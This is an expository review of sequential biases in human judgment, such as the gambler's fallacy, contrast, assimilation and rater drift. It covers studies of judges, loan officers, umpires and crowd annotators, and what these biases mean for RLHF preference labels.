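# Sequential contrast and gambler's-fallacy effects among human raters of AI outputs

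## How one judgment can affect the next

Sequential effects are errors that occur when a person judges many items in a row and one judgment affects the next. Psychologists have measured them in judgments of loudness, prices and Olympic dives, and economists have looked for them in courts and stock markets. People who rate AI outputs also judge one answer after another, and developers then treat their verdicts as facts about the answers.

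### From a rater's verdict to a trained model

Most of this judging is done for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, toward answers that people prefer. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first train the model on examples of good answers. Next, human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Developers use these records, called preference labels, to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to where it started. This last stage uses the reward model's scores in place of human judgments, so whatever the reward model learned from the raters, including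 their mistakes, affects the training.

The labels and the scores meet in the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible.

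Developers usually collect paired choices, but they also collect accept-or-reject labels and scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a score from 1 to 7, which is easy to average but which people calibrate differently. Public leaderboards use human votes for another purpose, to rank finished systems.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), written for practitioners, suggests collecting 100,000 to 500,000 pairs for a reward model, with three people judging each pair at $2 to $5 a comparison. Even the low end requires 300,000 human judgments. An AI judge costs about a tenth as much, and the guide puts its agreement with people at 85 to 90%. Human raters make their judgments in batches. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined text-labelling jobs with batches of 10, 20 or 100 items, where every worker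 on a batch saw the items in the same order.

The shared order matters because RLHF treats each label as a noisy reading of one stable preference. Independent errors average out as labels accumulate, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that errors pushing many raters the same way do not, and the reward model learns them. Their concern is stress among raters, for which they offer a hypothesis but no data yet. The same reasoning applies to any error that raters share, and a fixed item order can produce such errors.

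### Gambler's fallacy, contrast, assimilation and drift

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that, in a random sequence, an outcome that has just occurred is less likely to occur next. In 1796, the French mathematician Laplace described expectant fathers who heard that many boys had been born nearby and concluded that their own child would probably be a girl. Tversky and Kahneman (1982; first published 1971) connected such errors to a belief in a "law of small numbers", arguing that people expect even a short run to resemble the whole population, as if chance corrected itself.

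The economist Matthew Rabin later modeled this belief with an imaginary urn, and *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2014) extended the model from predictions to decisions. Suppose a rater thinks half of all answers are acceptable and pictures them as ten balls in an urn, five good and five bad. After one good ball comes out, four of the remaining nine are good, so the rater gives the next answer a 44% chance of being acceptable. After two good ones in a row, the figure is 3 in 8, or about 38%. The true chance is 50% throughout. The rater then reads the answer and combines this mistaken expectation with what is on the page. The expectation can affect the judgment much more when the answer is borderline than when it is obviously good or bad.

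Sequential contrast means judging an item worse because the one before it was good, or better because the one before it was bad. In classic social psychology experiments, Pepitone and DiNubile (1976) found that people judged a crime less severe after reading about an egregious one, and Kenrick and Gutierres (1980) found that male students rated women as less attractive after watching videos of beautiful actresses. Annotators sometimes notice the effect in themselves. One who scored texts for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

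Contrast and the gambler's fallacy can lead a rater to the same verdict, but they begin at different times. *A Tough Act to Follow* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2017), a study of how investors react to company earnings, describes contrast as an error of perception and the gambler's fallacy as an error of expectation. A rater forms the expectation before seeing the next item, while contrast makes the item look better or worse than it should only once the rater sees it.

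Assimilation is the opposite effect, in which a rater judges an item as closer to the previous one than it is. A common explanation is anchoring, in which the rater starts from the last score and adjusts it too little. Researchers have not settled why people assimilate on some occasions and contrast on others, but similarity seems to matter. In PsyPost's *Our psychological biases mean order matters when we judge items in sequence* (2017), the psychologist Robin Kramer describes an experiment on gymnastics scores in which participants showed assimilation when told that two consecutive gymnasts had the same nationality, and contrast when told that their nationalities differed. Kramer's own study of Olympic synchronized diving found contrast, perhaps because those judges train themselves to look for tiny differences.

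Rater drift is a gradual change in the standard that a rater, or a whole pool of raters, applies to the same quality of work. The idea comes from educational testing, where markers may grade scripts for hours or days. Hoskens and Wilson, in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated the severity of essay markers over five successive periods and found that the markers drifted toward the average. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, says that severity tends to change gradually, so a marker's strictness in one session depends on their strictness in the session before. Drift can mislead testing agencies by creating a false trend. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, warn that if this year's markers are harsher than last year's, the estimated change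 in students' performance will be biased.

The four effects change ratings in different ways. Suppose a rater sees a middling AI answer, worth 5 out of 10, straight after an excellent one worth 9. Contrast lowers the middling answer's score, perhaps to 4, and assimilation raises it, perhaps to 6. The gambler's fallacy depends on the rater's previous decision, whatever the quality of the previous answer. The rater will lean toward rejecting the middling answer if they accepted the excellent one, and toward accepting it if they misread the excellent one and rejected it. With drift, the same answer might get a 5 in May and a 4 in November, whatever came before it.

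Researchers can separate some of these effects by design. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, used a medical school exam in which examiners scored filmed performances between live students. Some examiners saw a given film early and others saw it late, some after strong students and others after weak ones. On a scale from 6 to 27, the films averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late, which indicates drift, but the strength of the preceding students made no detectable difference, so there was no sign of contrast. Earlier experiments had found moderate contrast effects among medical examiners who used general marking scales. The examiners in this study had detailed prompts for each task, which Yeates and colleagues mention as one possible reason for the difference.

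### The regression behind the later studies

Experiments with planted items are rare, and most researchers have to work with records of ordinary judging. They use some version of one regression, a formula that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome:

current judgment = constant + b × previous judgment + c × true quality + random error

For scores, b is how many points the current score changes for each extra point on the previous one. For yes-or-no verdicts, b is the probability of a yes after a yes minus the probability of a yes after a no.

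If the order is random and the rater judges each answer on its own, b should be zero, because the quality of one answer carries no information about the quality of the next. The quality term controls for runs of good or bad answers, which can occur in unshuffled sequences and, by chance, in shuffled ones. Without it, such runs could be mistaken for an effect of order. In practice, researchers approximate true quality with a measure such as an expert's label or the average score from fifteen or more raters.

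A positive b points to assimilation, while a negative b is negative autocorrelation, meaning that each decision tends to be the opposite of the one before, beyond what the merits of the cases explain. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue use a negative b to calculate the share of verdicts that the effect flipped, as 2 × |b| × a × (1 − a), where a is the overall share of yes verdicts. If raters accept half of all answers and b is −0.05, the effect has flipped 2.5% of verdicts.

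Differences between raters can bias the estimate. Suppose one rater accepts 80% of answers, another accepts 20% of the same answers, and neither is influenced by the previous item. In their pooled records, a yes probably came from the lenient rater, so the chance that the next verdict is yes is 68% after a yes and 32% after a no. The regression would give a b of +0.36 even though there is no sequential effect. Slow drift has a similar result because it makes neighboring verdicts alike. Subtracting each rater's average to correct for this goes too far in a short sequence. If some verdicts are above a person's average, the others must be below it, which makes b negative even without a sequential effect. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue instead use a moving average of each person's decisions, and Mathur and colleagues use each worker's overall share of "true" labels, excluding the current label.

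Even a clean negative b is ambiguous, because good answers tend to get good verdicts. If raters are harsher after a yes, they may be reacting to the yes itself, as the gambler's fallacy predicts, or to the quality of the answer that earned it, which would be contrast. Both effects make b negative, so telling them apart requires adding a term for the previous item's true quality.

Psychologists who study perception have used that longer version of the regression since 1977, when Jesteadt, Luce and Green recommended it. In *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, Matthews and Stewart (2009) applied it to price guesses from 25 people, who each saw the same 100 Ikea chairs in a different random order. A guess tended to be about 12% higher if the previous guess had been twice as high, and about 2% lower if the previous chair had really cost twice as much. Guesses thus shifted toward the person's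 previous guess (assimilation) and away from the previous chair's actual price (contrast). Together, the two effects explained under 4% of the variation in guesses. A regression with only the previous guess would have combined them into one estimate.

Chen, Moskowitz and Shue ran this kind of test on asylum and loan decisions. Holding the last verdict fixed, they found no extra tendency to reject a case after a very strong one, which favors the gambler's fallacy over contrast. In the version published under the same title (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016), they are more cautious and say they cannot completely rule out contrast. Their caution seems right, because contrast depends on quality as the decision-maker perceived it, and the verdict may be better evidence of that perception than anything in the file. So b can still include some contrast even when the formula accounts for previous quality.

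### Absolute and comparative judgment

How much these effects matter for AI depends on the question raters answer. In an absolute judgment, the rater judges an item against a remembered standard, for example by scoring it out of ten or calling it "acceptable". In a comparative judgment, the rater sees two items together and chooses the better one. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone worked out the theory of comparative judgment in 1927. The method is attractive because the rater does not need to remember a standard.

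*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) models votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbot answers. A visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie, or declare that both are bad. In the model, a voter declares both bad if the better answer falls below the voter's threshold, and otherwise votes for the better answer. With a threshold of 5.5, a voter comparing answers worth 5 and 6 votes for the 6. If the threshold rises to 6.5, because the voter has just read something excellent or has grown used to better chatbots over the past year, the voter declares both bad but would still pick the 6 if required to name the better answer.

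The protection is weaker when voters can decline to choose, because a higher threshold also changes which pairs produce a winner. On Arena, though, voters' choices between unchanged models held steady through 2024, while their absolute verdicts on those models grew harsher.

Raters also agree with each other more when they compare items than when they score them. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, five experts to each type of painting, using both paired choices and scores from 1 to 5. Agreement was 0.795 for the paired choices and 0.697 for the scores, where 1 means identical rankings. But paired choices alone cannot show whether the top painting is any good or how it would compare with a painting of another type, so Zhao and colleagues needed the scores as well.

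Raters who compare two answers side by side can in principle still commit the gambler's fallacy, because it depends only on their having made earlier judgments. A rater who has picked the left-hand answer four times in a row may feel that the right-hand one is due. If the software assigns the sides at random, this error makes the labels noisier without favoring strong or weak systems.

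## Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues ran the regression on American immigration judges, Indian loan officers and Major League Baseball umpires. All three groups alternated between decisions more often than the merits of their cases could explain. The effect, whose cause is still disputed, was usually small, but it was larger when cases were close or when the decision-makers were not paid for accuracy.

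### The urn model and its predictions

In Rabin's ten-ball urn, one approval lowers the expected chance that the next case is good from 1/2 to 4/9, and one rejection raises it to 5/9. The decision-maker then combines this expectation with a noisy signal, such as a loan file or a glimpse of a pitch, and says yes if the resulting belief passes some cutoff.

The combination is easiest to follow in odds. After an approval, the imagined odds that the next case is good are 4 to 5, and after a rejection they are 5 to 4. Suppose the next file is perfectly ambiguous, meaning that good and bad borrowers are equally likely to produce it. The odds stay where they were, so an officer with a 50% cutoff rejects the file after an approval (44%) and approves the same file after a rejection (56%). Now suppose good borrowers produce such a file nine times as often as bad ones. The odds become 36 to 5 or 45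 to 4, which is 88% or 92%, and the officer approves it either way. (The formula in the paper's appendix instead multiplies the unbiased belief by the ratio of the imagined chance to the true one. With a very good signal, that can give a belief above 100%.)

So decisions should alternate, most of all when the evidence is weak. Alternation should also be stronger after a streak. In Rabin's version, the urn refills after every third case. If the decision-maker is equally likely to be at any of the three points in that cycle, the expected chance of a good case averages 44% after two approvals, 48% after a rejection and then an approval, 52% after an approval and then a rejection, and 56% after two rejections. Both the number of approvals and their order matter.

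The remaining prediction is that moderates, who approve about half of their cases, alternate more than people who approve or reject nearly everything. This is less obvious from the urn, because one ball shifts the expectation by a ninth whether the urn holds five good balls or nine. But a judge who denies almost everyone has few cases close enough for a shift of that size to change the decision. Chen and colleagues add in their November 2014 draft that such judges may feel very sure of their evidence, believing for instance that applicants from a certain country never deserve asylum.

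### Asylum judges

The asylum records cover 150,357 decisions by 357 judges in 45 courts between 1985 and 2013. A typical judge decided about two asylum cases a day, and judges granted 29% of applications. Each court assigned cases to its judges at random, and the judges took them in the order they arrived. If a war sent a wave of strong applicants to one city, every judge there would see them and consecutive decisions would become more alike, which would hide alternation rather than create it. Chen and colleagues also adjusted for the last five decisions by the judge and by the other judges in the same court.

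"Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy" checked whether asylum cases reached judges in random order by predicting each case's chance of success from details such as nationality, family size and whether the applicant had a lawyer. After a grant, the next case's predicted chance was about 0.3 percentage points higher. The order was therefore not perfectly random, but the difference worked against the paper's finding that judges were less likely to grant asylum after a grant. The check covers only details in the records.

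Across all the decisions, judges were 0.5 points less likely to grant asylum after a grant than after a denial, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Chen and colleagues then narrowed the sample in steps:

- Leaving out judges who granted fewer than 20% or more than 80% of similar cases raised the effect to 1.1 points.
- Keeping only cases that followed another on the same day raised it to 1.6.
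- Requiring both applicants to have come by the same route, either applying on their own initiative or applying after the government had begun to remove them, raised it to 3.3.

Each step has a rationale, since the model predicts more alternation among moderates, and a recent, similar case comes to mind more easily. Still, the 3.3-point figure applies to about a sixth of the decisions.

Within that sixth, the effect was 6.2 points when consecutive applicants had the same nationality and 2.0 when they did not. It was 4.8 points among judges with less than eight years' experience and 1.6 among the rest. Individual judges also alternated less as they gained experience. Experienced judges may learn more from the evidence in front of them, so the expectation influences them less, even if they understand chance no better than other judges.

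Subtracting each judge's own average makes independent decisions seem to alternate. If a fair coin gives three heads in six tosses, the other five tosses are 40% heads after a head is set aside and 60% heads after a tail is set aside, which produces a b of −0.2. For n independent decisions, the false correlation is −1/(n − 1). A judge with 100 decisions, the fewest that Chen and colleagues allowed, would show a false effect of about one percentage point, twice the real estimate for the whole sample. They therefore calculated each judge's average without the current decision. When they used the ordinary average as a check, the estimates were slightly more negative, as expected.

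### Loan officers

The loan data come from an experiment that Cole, Kanz and Klapper ran in India to study incentive pay. Experienced officers from commercial banks reviewed old applications on a computer, six per session, in random order. The experimenters knew how each loan had turned out, so they could tell whether a decision was right. The officers were right about 64% of the time, approving 78% of the good loans and 62% of the bad ones. They knew their decisions would not affect any real borrower.

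The experimenters assigned each session to one of three pay schemes. Under flat pay, an officer earned 20 rupees for approving any loan and nothing for rejecting one. A stronger scheme paid 20 rupees for approving a good loan, 10 for rejecting any loan and nothing for approving a bad one. The strongest paid 50 for approving a good loan and took away 100 for approving a bad one.

Loan officers on flat pay were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan if they had approved the previous one, and moderates were 23 points less likely. When pay depended on accuracy, the effect was close to zero for officers overall and about 5 points for moderates. Adjusting for the true quality of the current loan barely changed these estimates, which means the officers were making mistakes.

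Going by the sample shares in the paper, the 23-point estimate rests on only roughly 280 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 35 points. Flat pay removed the reward for accuracy, but it also meant that every rejection cost the officer 20 rupees. An officer who wanted to look conscientious without losing much money might have rationed rejections, although the banks would see only an overall accuracy score.

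The fitted effect also shrinks as officers spend more time on the current file, from about 13 points at one minute to 2 points at the average of three and a half minutes. Officers set their own reading times, so those who took longer may differ in other ways.

The loan results are harder to interpret because the loans in each session were effectively drawn without replacement. The experimenters had tried to put four good loans and two bad ones in every session, and 85% of sessions had exactly that mix. In those sessions, three of the remaining five loans were good if the first was good, compared with four of five if the first was bad. In Chen and colleagues' 2015 slides, a good loan lowered the chance that the next was good by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the pay scheme, so an officer who expected reversals was partly correct.

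The experimenters had told the officers that the files came at random from a large pool, about two-thirds of it good. Chen and colleagues argue that officers who had worked out the true design would have used it most when they were paid for accuracy, but the officers alternated least under those conditions. Better-educated officers also alternated less. These findings are good evidence that the officers were not deliberately exploiting the design.

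The balance could also have created alternation without any expectation, because good and bad files really did alternate. That effect must have been tiny, since the officers were so poor at telling the files apart. If approval depended only on whether a loan was good, the approval rates above imply a b of about −0.006, or roughly half a point. Something else must explain the 8 points, but because the files did alternate, these sessions are poor evidence that expecting a reversal is a fallacy.

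### Umpires

When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire calls it a strike if it crossed a defined zone over home plate and a ball if it missed. Cameras record where the pitch went to within about a centimeter. Chen and colleagues analyzed about 1.5 million such calls made by 127 umpires from 2008 to 2012, and found that 87% were correct.

Pitchers choose where to throw, so the order of pitches is not random. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for each pitch's location, speed and spin, whether it was truly in the zone, and the state of the game. Any remaining influence of the last call is then an error. The pitchers' choices worked against the finding, because after a called strike, the next pitch that the batter let go was 1.7 percentage points more likely to be a true strike.

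Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their last call had been a strike, and 1.5 points less likely if the two pitches were consecutive. The effect was 3.5 points on pitches within an inch and a half of the zone's edge, which umpires called correctly only 60% of the time, and 0.2 points on obvious pitches. This is the clearest support for the prediction that the effect is larger when evidence is weak, because cameras measured how difficult each call was.

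### How many decisions changed

The formula for the share of reversed decisions assumes only that the bias does not change a, the overall share of yes decisions. The chance of a yes falls from a to a − |b|(1 − a) after a yes and rises to a + |b|a after a no. A share a of decisions follow a yes and the other 1 − a follow a no, so lost approvals and extra approvals each make up |b|a(1 − a) of all decisions, for a total of 2|b|a(1 − a).

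| Sample | Drop in chance of a yes after a yes | Share of decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum, narrowest sample | 3.3 points | 1.6% |
| Loans, flat pay, all officers | 8 points | 2.6% |
| Loans, flat pay, moderates | 23 points | 9% |
| Umpires, uninterrupted calls | 1.5 points | 0.6% |

The umpire share comes from applying the formula to umpires' 31% rate of strike calls, and it equals just under one call every two games. For all 150,357 asylum decisions, the formula gives 0.2%, or about 340 decisions in 28 years.

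When people are often mistaken, some reversed decisions undo errors, and the paper's appendix includes a correction for this. If the moderate loan officers were as accurate as everyone else on flat pay (66%), reversing 9% of their decisions lowered their accuracy by only about 3.5 points.

### Quotas, fairness and contrast

A judge who privately aims to grant three cases in ten would also deny more cases after a grant. Such a judge would respond to the number of grants in the last two cases, regardless of their order. But order did matter for asylum judges. Compared with cases that followed two denials, the chance of a grant was 5.5 percentage points lower after two grants, 3.7 points lower after a denial and then a grant, and 0.8 points lower after a grant and then a denial. Umpires showed the same ordering, as the urn model predicts.

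Loan officers did not show this pattern. They were less likely to approve after an approval and then a rejection than after a rejection and then an approval. The difference was just statistically significant in the full sample (p = 0.048) and disappeared among moderates. Chen and colleagues reasonably point to the small sample, but the result still counts against the simple urn model.

Umpires' tendency to alternate was stronger after correct calls (1.8 points) than after incorrect ones (0.7 points). If they were alternating out of fairness, making up for a harsh call with a generous one, the effect should have been larger after incorrect calls. Decision-makers might also understand chance but worry that other people will read a streak as bias. That is hard to exclude for asylum judges, but it fits the loan experiment badly because nobody outside would see the order of the decisions.

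Sequential contrast is the most serious alternative to the gambler's fallacy explanation. It predicts a negative coefficient on the previous case's quality when the previous verdict is held fixed. The coefficient for loans, using the officers' own quality scores, was +0.007 with a standard error of 0.010. The coefficient for asylum cases was also slightly positive.

The loan result is more persuasive than the asylum result because an officer's own score is close to what the officer perceived, while the asylum measure is only a prediction from the applicant's characteristics. But even a negative coefficient would not have ruled out the gambler's fallacy, because people may expect a reversal more strongly when they are surer that the last case was good. Umpires, however, alternated more after obvious calls than after ambiguous ones, which is what contrast would produce and is hard to explain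 as an attempt to be fair.

The explanation for this pattern changed from draft to draft. In February 2014, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) attributed it to judges who saw streaks as signs of bias and corrected for them. By November they favored the gambler's fallacy and called contrast unlikely to be a major cause, though they softened that judgment in the published version. The main estimates hardly changed over this period, so the alternation is better established than any explanation for it.

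### Interviews and Bayesian umpires

The largest later field study supports a contrast effect rather than the gambler's fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, examined about 37,000 interviews, most for a German study grant and the rest for jobs at a consulting company. Grant interviewers saw twelve candidates over two days in nearly random order and had no quota. Two other evaluators rated each candidate separately, which provided a measure of quality that did not depend on the interviewer. Radbruch and Schiprowski also preregistered their main analyses, a useful safeguard given how much the asylum estimate varies with the choice of sample.

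In relative terms, a grant candidate who followed a yes was about 15% less likely to get a yes, and a job candidate about 40% less likely. By the same measure, the umpires' 1.5-point effect is about 5%. A rise in the previous candidate's quality hurt a candidate a quarter to nearly half as much as an equal drop in the candidate's own quality. The effect appeared among grant interviewers even though they could revise their scores after meeting everyone.

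Radbruch and Schiprowski use more detailed patterns in the data to separate contrast from the gambler's fallacy. The effect was stronger when consecutive candidates were similar, for example in gender or field of study, and a candidate's strength in one area hurt the next person most in that same area. A general feeling that a "no" is due would not obviously produce these patterns. The researchers conclude that interviewers compare each candidate with similar ones they remember, and that their tests rule out simple versions of the gambler's fallacy, though more elaborate versions could explain part of the data. The same-nationality result for asylum judges also fits this kind of comparison.

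Other researchers have questioned whether umpires are wrong to let expectations influence their calls. Green and Daniels (2014), in *What Does it Take to Call a Strike*, analyzed more than a million pitches and found, like Chen and colleagues, that umpires were reluctant to call two strikes in a row. They also found that the strike zone shrank when the batter already had two strikes. Green and Daniels treated both patterns as biases. Guy Molyneux argued in Baseball Prospectus in 2016 that the shrinking zone is sensible, because with two strikes pitchers usually throw outside the zone and batters swing at anything close, so a pitch that the batter lets go is probably a ball. Green and Daniels later came to a similar view, concluding that umpires combine accurate expectations with what they see roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes (quoted in Gelman, 2017, *Chris Moore, Guy Molyneux, Etan Green,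 and David Daniels on Bayesian umpires*).

This explains why calls change with the count of balls and strikes, but not why they alternate. When Chen and colleagues held the count fixed, a strike was slightly more likely after a strike, so an umpire with accurate expectations would have leaned toward repeating the call.

In both accounts, expectations affect close calls, and they may change what the umpire sees. Kapons and Kelly (2022), in *Biased Inference due to Prior Beliefs*, report that umpires, like financial and economic forecasters, interpret new evidence in favor of what they already believe. If so, the two leading explanations are harder to separate, because a rater who expects a bad case may then perceive it as worse, and the gambler's fallacy could thus produce a contrast effect.

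The later work is less encouraging about experience and training than the 2016 results. Chen and colleagues had found that more accurate umpires alternated less, by about a quarter for each standard deviation of accuracy. *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls* (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024) followed 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015, while the league monitored and trained them. The umpires' calls became more accurate and consistent, but their bias toward the home team stayed about the same, and the count's influence on their calls shrank only partly. Flannagan and colleagues did not track alternation, but their results show that accuracy can improve while a bias persists. Among the grant interviewers, experience from earlier workshops did not reduce the influence of the previous candidate. That influence was weaker after longer breaks between interviews, but it persisted when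 the program told interviewers about it.

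## Crowd workers labelling text

In 2017, Mathur and colleagues analyzed labels from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, using a regression similar to the one in the 2016 study of judges, loan officers and umpires. Workers tended to alternate their yes-or-no labels, but their scores for translations moved toward the previous score. The paper is short, and its data predate today's chatbots.

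### Alternation in yes-or-no labels

In one task, workers read two sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first. In another, they judged which of two events happened first. Ten workers labelled each batch.

| Workers included | Sentence task | Event task |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.10 (not significant) | +0.20 (not significant) |
| Those who did not give one label throughout | −0.19 | −0.51 |
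| Those at least 60% accurate | −0.17 | −0.57 |

These are logistic coefficients, which measure changes in log odds rather than percentage points. For an item that workers would otherwise call "true" half the time, −0.19 means they are about 5 points less likely to answer "true" after a "true" than after a "false", and −0.51 means they are about 13 points less likely. For an item they would normally call "true" 90% of the time, the drops are about 2 and 5 points. The umpires' effect on borderline pitches was 3.5 points.

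The event-task estimate changes sign depending on which workers are included. The estimate for all workers is negative in the paper's text but positive in its table. Workers who give every item the same label raise b, which can hide alternation among the rest. Excluding workers for repetitive labelling could overstate how much workers alternate, but excluding them for inaccuracy, regardless of their label patterns, gives nearly the same estimates.

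The negative coefficients could reflect either the gambler's fallacy or contrast, because the regression has no term for the previous item's true label.

### Assimilation in translation scores

For the translation data, workers used a slider from 0 to 100 to score how well English translations kept the meaning of Spanish news sentences. At least 15 workers scored each batch of 100 items. The batches included repeated items, expert translations and deliberately damaged ones to catch careless workers. Mathur and colleagues put the scores on a common scale by subtracting each worker's average and dividing by that worker's standard deviation.

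For good workers, b was +0.03 and the coefficient on true quality was 0.74. For workers who had failed the quality checks, b was +0.19 and the coefficient on true quality was only 0.26, so the previous score mattered about three-quarters as much as the quality of the translation. Some of this effect may come from boredom rather than assimilation, because a bored worker who leaves the slider in one area for a while, then in another, would also produce a positive b.

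Among good workers, the effect faded from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were learning how to use the scale. It did not fade among the rejected workers. In a third dataset, workers scored news headlines for several emotions, with six other ratings between consecutive scores for the same emotion. Good workers showed no significant effect in that dataset.

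Trained raters also assimilate their labels to earlier ones. Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022), in *The Crowd is Made of People*, studied more than 300,000 labels from almost 600 judges who rated web pages for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The judges saw pages in random order, earned an hourly wage and faced regular audits. If the first label in a session was "bad", later labels were 9% more likely to be "bad" and 14% less likely to be "perfect". This effect disappeared after about ten items.

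Thomas and colleagues review earlier search studies that found effects in opposite directions. In one, judges who began with twenty high-quality documents scored the following ones lower, which is contrast. In another, judges who first saw a "perfect" document were more likely to call the next one "perfect". So the difference between scores and yes-or-no labels cannot fully explain the opposite effects. Perhaps a single score serves as an anchor, while a long run of good items raises the standard.

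If the effect is strongest at the start, a warm-up may help. Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024), in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, had annotators begin with a small, carefully chosen set of reviews. This substantially reduced the annotators' average error compared with no warm-up or a random one. However, giving everyone the same warm-up could also anchor them all in the same way.

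### Why averaging does not remove a shared bias

Mathur and colleagues found that averaging several workers' scores for each translation reduced the effect of the previous item but did not remove it. They divided translations into three groups according to whether the previous item had a low, middle or high score. With one worker per item, translations that followed a high-scoring item scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging 5 workers reduced the gap to 0.14, and averaging 15 reduced it to 0.12.

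The gap persisted because all the workers saw the items in the same order, so adding workers reduced random error but not the bias caused by the preceding item.

Suppose a good item raises the next score by 0.06 and a bad one lowers it by 0.06, which gives the gap of 0.12. If 15 workers all see a translation right after a good one, its average score is 0.06 too high, and adding more workers who see the same order would not help. If each worker has a separate random order, about five see the translation after a good item, five after a bad one and five after a middling one. The effects mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.013. With three workers, the typical error is about 0.03, and with one it is 0.05. Mathur and colleagues therefore recommend a separate random order for each worker. This takes almost no extra effort, but it helps little when an item has only one label.

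The 0.12 estimate comes from raw averages that aren't adjusted for the quality of the translations being compared, so it depends on the shuffle having spread the good ones evenly. A shuffle of 1,200 items can leave a small imbalance, and averaging would preserve that imbalance along with the bias. A b of 0.03 would produce a gap of only about 0.07 for a single worker, because the top and bottom thirds of a bell curve are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. But the regression probably understates the effect, because its measure of true quality is the average score from workers who shared an order, which already contains some of the bias.

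How much this matters depends on how people use the scores. To rank translation systems, researchers average over many sentences, and each system's sentences follow good and bad items about equally often. Mathur and colleagues expect little distortion in these rankings, although someone could cheat by always placing a system's output after good translations. Scores for individual sentences remain biased, and developers use them to train automatic metrics, which score translations without a human. Reward models also learn from labels on individual answers. If the answers are shown in random order, the error is unrelated to their content, so it makes the labels noisier without teaching the model to prefer a particular style.

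Agreement between raters is also misleading when they all see the items in the same order. If the preceding item biases them in the same direction, they will agree more, and a project that judges quality by agreement will overestimate the quality of their labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that correlated errors also leave a dataset with fewer independent judgments than labels.

Giving each annotator a different order can make the annotations look less reliable. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, each annotator scored 1,000 texts in a different random order. The correlations between annotators were moderate, from 0.53 to 0.68, and the paper suggests that the different orders may partly explain this. A single order might have raised the correlations while making the average scores less accurate.

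Conditions other than item order can also affect many raters at once. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which normally varied by about 0.1 points from day to day, changed by almost 1.5 points nearly overnight. The change came mostly from judges in a few countries, and it disappeared when Bing collected new labels. Thomas and colleagues suspect a religious festival, which may have left many judges tired or hungry.

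### Later tweets in a batch

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of an item's position in a batch rather than that of the item before it. They analyzed 44,550 labels from 908 people in the United States, who each judged whether each of 50 tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hate speech and about 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive.

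Beck and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and showed each batch in the same order to all 15 of its annotators, so only 60 different tweets appeared at each position. If the later tweets happened to be milder, the labels would decline even if the annotators' judgment never changed.

This also makes the result less certain than the published statistics imply. The standard error on the hate-speech slope is 0.015 points per tweet, which is what 44,550 independent labels would give. But 15 labels on the same tweet in the same position are not independent. The correct standard error is somewhere between 0.015 and the value it would have if all 15 annotators always agreed, which is nearly four times as large and about the size of the slope itself.

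Even if the decline is real, its cause is unclear. Beck and colleagues lean toward fatigue or boredom, but annotators might instead have become harder to shock after reading dozens of offensive tweets. In two of the study's five versions, annotators went through the whole batch twice, once for each question, and fatigue should have reduced positive labels on the second pass. The starting rate for offensive language was lower on a second pass than on a first (55% against 60%), but the rate for hate speech was slightly higher (35% against 34%). Showing the same tweet early to some annotators and late to others, in a design like that of the medical exam study, would help to establish whether the decline is real and what causes it.

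### Five circles in every order

Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, avoided the problem of a fixed order by showing five circles in all 120 possible orders, with two workers assigned to each order. The workers saw one circle at a time and estimated where its size ranked in the full set, from the bottom 10% to the top 10%. They could not change earlier answers.

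Workers were cautious at first and gave more extreme scores later. The two smallest circles scored lower when they appeared later, while the largest scored somewhat higher. In a follow-up experiment, 25 workers rated the same five large circles twice, in different random orders, and their average score fell from 7.94 out of 10 to 6.78.

Wang and Pananjady explain the early caution as a reasonable response to missing information. A person who has seen one item cannot know how it compares with the rest, so their model puts its score in the middle. For the item in position t, the model is:

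score = r / (t + 1) + random error

Here r is the item's rank among those seen so far, counting up from the lowest. If all orders are equally likely, estimating the item's final relative rank as r / (t + 1) gives the smallest expected squared error.

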